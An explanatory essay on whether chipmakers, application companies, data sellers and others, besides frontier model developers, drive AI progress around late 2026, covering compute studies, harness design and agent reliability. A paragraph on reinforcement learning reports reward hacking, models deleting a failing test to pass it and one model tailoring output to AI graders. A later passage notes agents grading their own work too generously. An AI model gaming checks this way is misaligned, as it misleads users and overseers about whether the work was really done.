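# Which kinds of organisations, besides language model developers, could drive advances in frontier AI

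## What a frontier AI system is made of and who supplies each part

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date. In late 2026, these are large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce text, together with the software that lets them act on a computer. The *model developers* are the few companies that train the leading models from scratch, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The *outside actors* are the many other organisations that contribute chips, data, test problems, software or customers. People in the field disagree about whether outside actors only assist the model developers or sometimes lead. The answer affects whether the next large advances might come from the same few companies, from outsiders, or from outsiders that the developers buy or come to rely on.

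### Training the model

Work on a model begins with *pretraining*, in which developers collect text from across the internet, filter it, and have the model predict it piece by piece. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Researchers measure the size of a run by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hours of chip time are a more tangible measure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers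 build AI systems that carry out tasks. The International AI Safety Report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This expense largely explains why there are so few model developers.

Pretraining produces a *base model*. The term also covers any trained model that someone else trains further or builds a system around. Some developers publish the parameters, making the model an *open-weight model*, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify. Others keep the parameters private and sell access to the model.

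*Post-training* then shapes the model for particular uses. Developers may show it examples of good answers or use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. A task, a place to attempt it and an automatic grader together make an *environment*. Many environments are ordinary software, but the place can also be a simulated room or road, and it might be a *world model*, a model that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes a world model called Genie 4, in which a user types a prompt and steers through the world that the model generates at 24 frames a second.

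RL trains models to exploit gaps in their graders. For example, a model asked to make a failing test pass can be rewarded for deleting the test. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well in a way the designers of the score did not intend, and the newest models still do it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, whether or not the user wanted it. A supplier of environments therefore has to provide sound graders as well as many tasks.

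Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using extra compute when a model is run, so that it can work through intermediate steps before it answers. Larger pretraining runs still help. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as needing a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour, so an organisation that could never afford to pretrain a frontier model might still be able to afford to post-train one.

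### One coding task, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. The instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model make up the *harness*, which some sources call a "scaffold".

Suppose a programmer finds that her company's billing software charges customers twice on 29 February, and she asks a coding tool to fix the bug. The harness assembles the model's input from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, her message and perhaps a list of files. The model outputs a tool call (a structured request) to search the code for the function that sets renewal dates. Nothing runs on her machine until the harness has checked the request against its permissions. The harness then runs the search in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer)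 and adds the result to the model's next input, shortened if it is long. In later tool calls, the model requests to open a file and then to change four lines. The harness makes the change and keeps a record so that it can undo it. The model then requests to run the software's tests. One fails, the harness adds the error message to the model's input, and the tests pass after a second edit. The model outputs a message that the work is finished, the harness ends the loop, and the programmer reads the change and accepts it.

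Guo and colleagues write such an agent as a pair, *A* = ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, where *M* is the model (or several models) and *H* the harness. They divide *H* into six jobs:

- observation, which turns raw signals such as error messages into something the model can use;
- context, which selects what goes into each input;
- control, which runs the cycle and decides when to retry, delegate or stop;
- action, which turns the model's requests into operations on the computer;
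- state, which stores plans, logs and files between steps;
- verification and governance, which tests the work, enforces limits and reverses mistakes.

*Agent workflow design* means deciding how the agent splits a task, which tools it has and how its work is checked. These choices sit outside the model's parameters, so an engineer can improve or worsen the workflow without changing the model.

The programmer's fix may have had one main supplier or half a dozen. If her tool is Claude Code, Anthropic made both the model and the harness, as OpenAI does with Codex. If it is OpenHands, volunteers and researchers can read and alter the harness, and the model may come from somewhere else. Her tool could also be a product from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to a report in The New Stack, relayed by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, Cognition announced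 a coding model called SWE-2.1, which it trained with RL on an open-weight base that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had pretrained. The chips probably came from Nvidia or Google, and the data centre may belong to Amazon or Microsoft. Her own colleagues wrote the tests. Her click on "accept" is *user feedback*, which the company that runs the tool may be able to learn from.

Anyone who packages the code as it stood before the fix with her bug report and the tests has the basic parts of an environment. Cognition did something similar for a benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades each attempt on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, runs those tasks in its own harness, Stirrup. In October the best score was 46%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Producing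 that score took tasks from an application company, a harness from a testing company and a model from a model developer.

### The kinds of outside actor

Six kinds of organisation recur in arguments about who moves the frontier.

- *Application companies* build products on language models, often ones that others trained. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an example.
- *Sellers of environments and training data* supply tasks, graders and expert-written answers. Surge AI is one of them, and it also wrote GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over 4,592 pages of documents that Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in September.
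- *Simulation and robotics companies* build artificial worlds to train in, or machines that act in the real one. Runway, best known for its video generator, also develops world models.
- *Firms with many users* can observe what people ask for and what they do with the result. Apple has this reach through its devices.
- *Chip and data-centre companies* supply the hardware for training and for daily use. Nvidia is the obvious case.
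- *Universities and open-source projects* publish methods and tools that anybody can take up. Researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent, which Guo and colleagues credit with the first experimental evidence that the design of an agent's interface matters.

Hardly any of these groups supplies only one part. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026), a survey of the year's business moves, mostly describes companies taking on another group's role. Amazon rents out data centres and sells access to other companies' models, but it also trains its own. On 1 December it released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Microsoft introduced seven in-house models in June while keeping its partnership with OpenAI. Apple's future models will build on Google's Gemini. Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the platform where much of the open-source community shares its models, though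 regulators have yet to approve the deal. Nvidia also plans to expand its own Nemotron models, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which cites CNBC. Google, a model developer, has moved in the opposite direction and now sells its own chips, called TPUs. It counted nearly 100 outside customers for them in November.

Robotics shows the same mixing. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, which was higher than most systems that specialists built to control robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*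 reports this result from Anthropic's announcement.

The clearest test of whether a company is a model developer is whether it pretrains large general-purpose models from scratch rather than starting from someone else's base model. Based on what has been reported about SWE-2.1, Cognition is not a model developer by this test. Amazon is one, although it earns its money largely as a supplier. For companies like Amazon, it makes more sense to ask which role they played in a particular advance than to assign them permanently to one category.

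### The frontier in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead the general rankings in early December 2026, with Google not far behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS reports, and now ranks first of 74 models on Artificial Analysis' index. It scores 65 points, against a median of 40 for comparable models (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and thezvi finds the two models tied at 62 when Fable runs at a lower setting. The research organisation Epoch AI also has them level on its own capabilities index. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 100.0% in a harness adapted to its provider and 70.3% in the standard one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the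 standard Epoch sets for employees. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Three senses of "driving" an advance

One way a company can "drive" AI is by setting the best result itself. An outside actor could do this by putting a developer's model in a better harness or by training an open-weight model further. The usual rankings are poorly suited to detecting gains from a better harness. For example, Artificial Analysis runs all the models it compares on FrontierCode in Stirrup, so the comparison excludes application companies' own harnesses. Six models shared the lead on the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's October index, and all six came from model developers, but that result was almost inevitable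 because the index compares models.

An organisation that further trains an open-weight model usually starts with a weaker model than the leading one. In the same October index, the best model on the open-weight list, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against 58 for the leader, and its parameters were not yet public. The best models that people could download scored 32. Artificial Analysis says the gap between the leader and the best listed open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12, but it replaced several of the index's tests between the two readings, and the new tests may account for some of the change. The gap also varies by test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests.

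An organisation can also drive advances by supplying an input that developers cannot do without. Developers buy many inputs from other companies, but a supplier they could quickly replace has little influence on the pace of progress. Even Nvidia's influence is limited, because Google trains models on its own TPUs and Microsoft had put its own Maia 200 chip into production by October for running trained models. To judge the influence of any supplier, whether of chips, environments or user data, one would need to know how much capability a developer would lose if the supplier stopped selling, and how long the developer would need to find or build a replacement.

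In the remaining sense, an organisation drives advances by influencing what models are trained to do. It can do this without owning a strong model or selling anything scarce, if developers adopt its idea of good work. Cognition released the benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. Artificial Analysis gave it 15% of the weight in its index the same day, and three weeks later OpenAI was quoting its new models' scores on the benchmark, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. OpenAI also quoted results on a legal test named after Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers.

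A quoted test score is weak evidence that the test influenced training, because developers choose tests on which their models do well. Stronger evidence would be a developer changing its training to meet someone else's standard. IBTimes UK reports an example that comes close, in which OpenAI trained Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for their slides, spreadsheets and documents. That standard came from the habits of office workers in general rather than from a single outside company.

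## The view that training compute and model developers drive progress

The simplest explanation for the model developers' lead is that they can pay for more computation than anyone else. On this view, capability rises with training compute. Better training methods and harnesses help, but rivals soon copy them, so the next advance comes from whoever can afford the next large training run.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the argument its historical basis in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same course of events in several fields. Chess programmers spent years building in what strong players know, and then in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go went the same way 20 years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition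 competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in detailed knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Human knowledge helped in the short term each time, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can make use of any amount of computation. (Some people apply the essay to agents too, and expect stronger models to make most of the harness unnecessary.)

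Sutton's essay is about methods, though, and doesn't discuss which companies will win. His argument depends on computation getting cheaper, which it does for everybody. A university that waited long enough could run the winning chess program too. To conclude that whoever can pay will lead, one must also assume that a company can get ahead of the falling price by spending more now, and that rivals can't make up the difference with better ideas. Researchers can at least try to measure how much progress comes from better ideas.

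### Separating compute from know-how

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the attempt with 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated its training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training data. They then fitted this equation, in which *y* is the score (corrected for guessing) and *c* is training compute:

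ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + period + company + residual

The left-hand side is the score in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps stay meaningful near 0% and 100%. The period term captures *shared algorithmic progress*, the better methods that all developers adopt over time. The company term is the "secret sauce", anything that lets one developer get higher scores than another from the same compute. The residual is whatever is specific to a single model.

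The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a model's odds on the test by a factor of about 2.2. Dividing any other term by β gives its equivalent in compute, as a power of ten. For example, the period term for the newest models is 0.69, and 0.69 divided by 0.79 is about 0.87. Shared progress from the first period to the last therefore had the same effect as using 10 to the power 0.87, or about 7.5, times as much compute.

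Across the whole sample, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores. Company effects account for 14–18%, shared progress for a few per cent, and nearly half is specific to individual models. The low figure for compute is weak evidence against the view that compute drives frontier progress, because most of the 809 models were nowhere near the frontier, and many are versions of the same base model that different people trained further (211 base models underlie 770 of the entries). Versions of the same base model count as having the same compute, so compute can't account for any difference between them.

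The results are very different at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute rose by a factor of about 5,000, or 3.7 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase adds 0.79, so compute alone would have added 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's company advantage over Meta added 0.3. The residual subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute, compared with OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did compared with Meta's.

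Technical progress matters most below the frontier. Over the period, the compute a major developer needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, or by nearly 8,000 when small developers are included. Developer-specific "secret sauce" and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. An outside actor with a modest budget can therefore reach older levels of ability, which is useful for building products but doesn't put it in the lead.

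The 80–90% figure is less certain than the general finding that compute is the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. When they dropped all such estimates, compute was still the largest factor. But the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute also depends on which models are included. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, they estimate it at 0.47 instead of 0.79, and the period term rises to 0.80. With those values, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and shared progress would be equivalent to a roughly 50-fold increase in compute rather than a 7.5-fold one. Sixty-one models are too few to settle which values are right.

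The company term also doesn't separate a developer's own inventions from good datasets, or from larger "teacher" models whose outputs help to train smaller ones. This makes it harder to tell which organisations drive progress. If Anthropic bought better training data from Surge AI, for example, the improvement would count towards Anthropic's company term.

### Why an idea can be worth more to a company with more compute

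Even progress that comes from ideas may favour the organisations that spend the most. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of this estimated gain. They replaced improvements in a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most single changes made less than a twofold difference to efficiency. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer design used in today's language models, together made only about an eightfold difference.

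They explain the gap by arguing that an innovation can help more at a larger scale. Suppose an old method and a new one do equally well with 1 unit of compute. Each halving of the error then takes 20 times as much compute with the old method, but only 10 times as much with the new one.

| Error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1/2 | 20 | 10 | 2-fold |
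| 1/4 | 400 | 100 | 4-fold |
| 1/8 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8-fold |

The same idea gives a twofold saving to a laboratory with 10 units of compute and an eightfold saving to one with 1,000 units. Someone who measured progress every year while budgets grew would therefore think that researchers kept inventing things, even though there had been only one invention and a lot more spending.

Gundlach and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. If the curves continue to 2023 compute budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text, contributes a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.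 Together these multiply to roughly 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations might give only a 20-fold gain.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because most of the 88% depends on LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while budgets in 2023 were around 10²². Epoch AI made this objection to an earlier version of the paper in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and added that the way gains grow with scale could change at larger scales. The qualitative point is easier to accept, since it only requires that some designs use large budgets better than others.

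Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than the algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design a 3.7-fold increase. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) had already argued for a similar conclusion. Millidge thinks that even the recent success of reinforcement learning is partly due to better data, because base models became good enough to get some attempts right and learn from them.

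This is more encouraging for outside actors, because an organisation can collect and filter text without a frontier developer's budget. But Patel and Han warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and bigger models may gain less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think model research was valuable mainly because it made enormous training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't detect.

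### GPT-5 and the compute that nobody counted

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the hardest case to reconcile with the compute view. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Scaling had probably not stopped working when GPT-4.5 came out, though many people concluded that it had, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much a larger pretraining run should help. By that measure, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get improvements than larger pretraining runs.

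That cheaper way was post-training for reasoning. Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example, in round numbers, in which a model like GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining.

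OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because post-training a model of that size would have taken more experiments, more time and perhaps more high-quality training data than OpenAI had, while Anthropic was ahead in coding. If so, OpenAI was limited in 2025 partly by a shortage of good tasks and data, both of which outside companies sell.

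Neither of the decomposition studies could have detected this. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering, and their sample ends in March 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the top model. They report that frontier progress appears less dependent on scale when the ten excluded reasoning models are added, though scale still matters most. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and exclude reinforcement learning and harnesses. Neither group measured what developers learn from their users. Their results are good evidence about the period of ever larger pretraining runs, but much weaker evidence about 2026.

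Defenders of the compute view can reply that "training compute" refers only to the final run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if one counts the experiments behind it. Epoch AI also doubts that a developer can repeat the saving for long. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training soon takes up a large part of the training compute, and scaling it further requires a larger run overall. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it made that forecast almost a year before GPT-6 Astra came out.

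### Ideas need compute too

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that media reports suggest OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. Researchers need large experiments because small ones can give misleading results. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas may work only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, and anyone who tried it might have dropped the idea.

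This makes the percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a developer spends a billion dollars' worth of compute on experiments and finds a method that makes its next model twice as efficient. The regression that Mertens and colleagues ran counts the method as secret sauce and doesn't count the compute used for the experiments at all. Developers also couldn't have used so many chips in one run without better model designs. Some of the progress needed both compute and better methods, and there is no correct way to divide it between them, so "80–90% compute" doesn't mean that everything else contributed only 10–20%.

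A good idea is therefore not enough for an outside organisation. Someone with a large cluster, usually a model developer or a cloud company, has to test whether the idea works at scale. Cursor's need for SpaceX's compute is an example of this dependence.

### How long a spending lead lasts

A company that spends less than the leader can still match the leader's earlier capabilities. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about a year behind, provided it had equally good methods and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other common estimates, which are closer to threefold or fourfold a year. At threefold a year, the same company would be about two years behind.

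Whether a year or two matters depends on what people want from the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. If the measure of performance has a ceiling, such as 100% on a fixed set of tasks, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Otherwise the developer that spends more keeps its lead or extends it.

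One can often describe the same ability either as performance on tasks of a fixed length or as the length of task a model can complete. An engineer who wants correct code for a task of fixed length will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while an engineer who wants to hand over longer and longer tasks will keep noticing the difference. Reliability works similarly. Going from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a benchmark, but it halves the number of failures, and under a standard scaling law it takes about 90 times as much training compute. For routine office work, an application company with a cheap open-weight model may soon have all the capability it needs. For research projects that take months, Fogelson and colleagues' argument implies that the developers with the largest budgets have a more lasting advantage.

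### Chip and data-centre companies as the outsiders that matter most

If compute determines who leads, the most important outside actors are the companies that make the chips and build the data centres, because a shortage of chips slows every developer that buys them, while a better harness improves one product.

The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year in September 2025, according to Epoch AI. The spending behind them is still rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For all of 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big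 tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion that year, much of it on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

These sums don't measure training compute, because the same data centres also serve users and rent capacity to other businesses. They are also a poor guide to who leads, because Anthropic and OpenAI head the general rankings and neither is among the four companies in Fitzgerald's count. Meta is one of the four, but Epoch AI points out that its Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 without clearly beating its rivals' best models. Most of the models that led between GPT-4's release and September 2025 used less training compute than Behemoth. A very large budget seems necessary for leading but clearly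 isn't sufficient.

Suppliers have more influence over the pace of progress than over which developer wins. Microsoft recently cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, Fitzgerald reports. Chipmakers have also started to help their customers raise money. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. Google, Meta and Amazon need outside money because their investments now exceed the cash their businesses bring in. Together they had $36.4 billion left after investing in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short.

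Investors who lend to these companies therefore also have some influence over the pace. If they became unwilling to cover the shortfall, compute would grow more slowly, and Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress would slow too and depend more on better methods. Outside organisations with good methods but little compute would then have a better chance of catching up than they do now.

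## The view that agent and application companies drive progress

Many people who build products on language models think that good methods already matter more than another large training run. They often see a model do much better after they change its instructions, its tools or the way it checks its work. These changes cost far less than training a model, so thousands of organisations can try them. In the strongest version of this view, the leading models can already do far more than people use them for, and the organisations that know a particular kind of work are best placed to discover what else the models can do.

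### Measuring improvements in units of compute

The argument predates today's agents. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training, including teaching it to use tools, writing better prompts, passing information between several copies of it, choosing the best of many answers, and producing better data for further training.

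To compare such different techniques, they used the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute *C* uses a technique, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute of *C′* to perform as well, the gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation there was no significant gain, even though one of Toolformer's tools was a translator.

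Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though some techniques made the model much more expensive to run. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9 on two maths tests and made each answer up to 10 times as expensive. Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26 on one of those tests, at 200 times the running cost. Davidson and colleagues concluded that a much wider range of actors could improve frontier models than could afford to train one.

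The researchers had little confidence in the individual figures, which they worked out from other people's papers. A high figure can also mean that extra compute is a poor way to improve at a particular test. One of their estimation methods gave a gain of 1.2 million for a maths technique, and they say that some of that method's estimates look implausibly high. The measure doesn't work at all for many agents, because a model without tools can't browse the web, however much compute went into training it.

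These improvements cost little enough that outsiders could make them, but model developers made many of those in the review. For instance, OpenAI taught GPT-3 to use a web browser, and Google produced the maths technique. Davidson and colleagues left open which actors had found the best techniques and what resources they had needed.

### From better models to better systems

In 2024, Matei Zaharia and colleagues popularised the term *compound AI systems*. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) follows them in defining such a system as one that uses several interacting components, such as models, search engines and programs that run code. Zaharia and colleagues claimed that the best results in AI were "increasingly obtained by compound systems with multiple components" (quoted in *StructuredRAG*, 2024). Lee and colleagues give the example of a language model that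 works with a logical solver on Olympiad-level maths problems. Google DeepMind built that system, so the shift to compound systems doesn't automatically favour organisations other than model developers.

In February 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, the entrepreneur and investor Zain Jaffer extended the argument to general AI in *Toward AGI*. He thinks language models will be one component of general AI but can't be enough by themselves, however powerful they get. He expects the next breakthroughs to come from how people use AI. He argues that the companies that build the infrastructure have historically led at the start of a technological revolution, and that the advantage passes to those who use the technology best once it is stable and widely available. He expects agents to take over whole workflows, such as processing legal contracts and managing customer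 support.

Jaffer also wrongly thought the race to build foundation models was ending. Amazon and Microsoft have since released their own models, and spending on data centres has kept rising steeply. His historical pattern may still hold, but it depends on the technology becoming stable, and language models haven't stabilised. He also doesn't say which other components general AI needs, or how a company that automates contracts would come to supply them.

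Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 engineers were arguing about whether an AI product's value comes mainly from the model ("Big Model") or from the software around it ("Big Harness"). The newsletter, which is written for people who build AI products, compares this to asking how much of a trader's $3 million profit is due to her skill and how much to the position she holds. Jerry Liu, who created a toolkit for connecting models to data, wrote that the harness "is Everything". He thinks the biggest barrier to getting value from AI is people's own ability to choose what the model sees and design its workflow. Boris Cherny of Anthropic favoured the model, calling Claude Code the thinnest possible wrapper around it, and OpenAI's Noam Brown expected better models to replace most scaffolds. Latent.Space notes that each side sells what it praises.

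### Designing a workflow, step by step

Suppose an accounting firm wants an agent to prepare a client's monthly accounts. Someone first has to split the task, perhaps into matching payments to invoices, investigating any mismatches, posting adjustments and writing a summary. Splitting helps because models can lose track of long jobs. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), a guide for programmers, suggests having one agent plan the work and another carry it out.

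The designer then chooses what the model sees. Models get worse at reasoning as their input fills up, so this model should get the month's bank statement and the client's rules rather than ten years of records. If a tool returns thousands of lines, the harness can show the model the beginning and end and save the rest in a file the model can open later. On very long jobs, the harness may need to clear the model's input and start again from a short handover note.

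Tools need similarly careful design. A tool that runs any command gives the model flexibility, while a narrow tool can prevent some mistakes. For example, a tool that posts entries to the accounts could reject any entry whose debits and credits don't balance. Each tool's description also takes up space in the model's input, and the guide recommends ten focused tools over fifty that overlap.

Models often don't check their work properly unless the harness makes them. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes the most common failure of a coding agent built by LangChain, a company that makes tools for agent developers. The agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain now intercepts the agent before it finishes and reminds it to compare its work with the original request. In the accounting case, the harness could compare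 the final balance with the bank's, which requires no judgement from the model. Where a check does require judgement, *Agent Harness Engineering* recommends a separate agent, because agents tend to grade their own work too generously.

If a check fails, the harness can send the error message back to the model, restore the last good version or ask a person for help. Simply trying again can waste a lot of money. LangChain's agent sometimes tried more than ten small variations of the same broken approach, so the company added a counter that triggers a suggestion to reconsider the approach after repeated edits to one file.

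Finally, the harness has to store anything the agent should remember from one month's accounts to the next, because the model's parameters don't change in between. A file of notes might record that the client's landlord sends invoices under a different company name. *Agent Harness Engineering* advises adding a rule only after a real failure, and deleting it once a better model makes it unnecessary.

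### Why checking matters so much on long tasks

Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose preparing the accounts takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A checker that catches and corrects 80% of the errors reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.4% per step, which raises the chance of success to 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%. With 200 steps, the same checker raises the chance of success from about 2% to about 45%.

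A better model could achieve the same thing, but training it might take enormously more compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's failures takes about 90 times as much training compute. If each further halving took another 90-fold increase, cutting failures by a factor of five would take more than 30,000 times as much.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the harness because it assumes that a good checker exists. Checking the bank balance will catch a wrong amount, but not a repair recorded as a new machine. Errors often aren't independent either. A model that misapplies one of the client's rules will probably do so every time, and a checker that uses the same model may make the same mistake.

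*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took splitting and checking to an extreme. Most of the team work at Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The leading models could usually solve it with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. The team used 20 disks, which take at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

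Their system used separate model calls for each move and showed the model only what it needed for that move. It kept asking for answers until one was *k* votes ahead of any other. It also threw away answers in the wrong format, since a formatting error often suggested that the reasoning had gone wrong too. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

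1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.98 and *k* = 3, the chance of a wrong step falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 118,000. The system finished the puzzle without error and didn't need the most advanced reasoning models.

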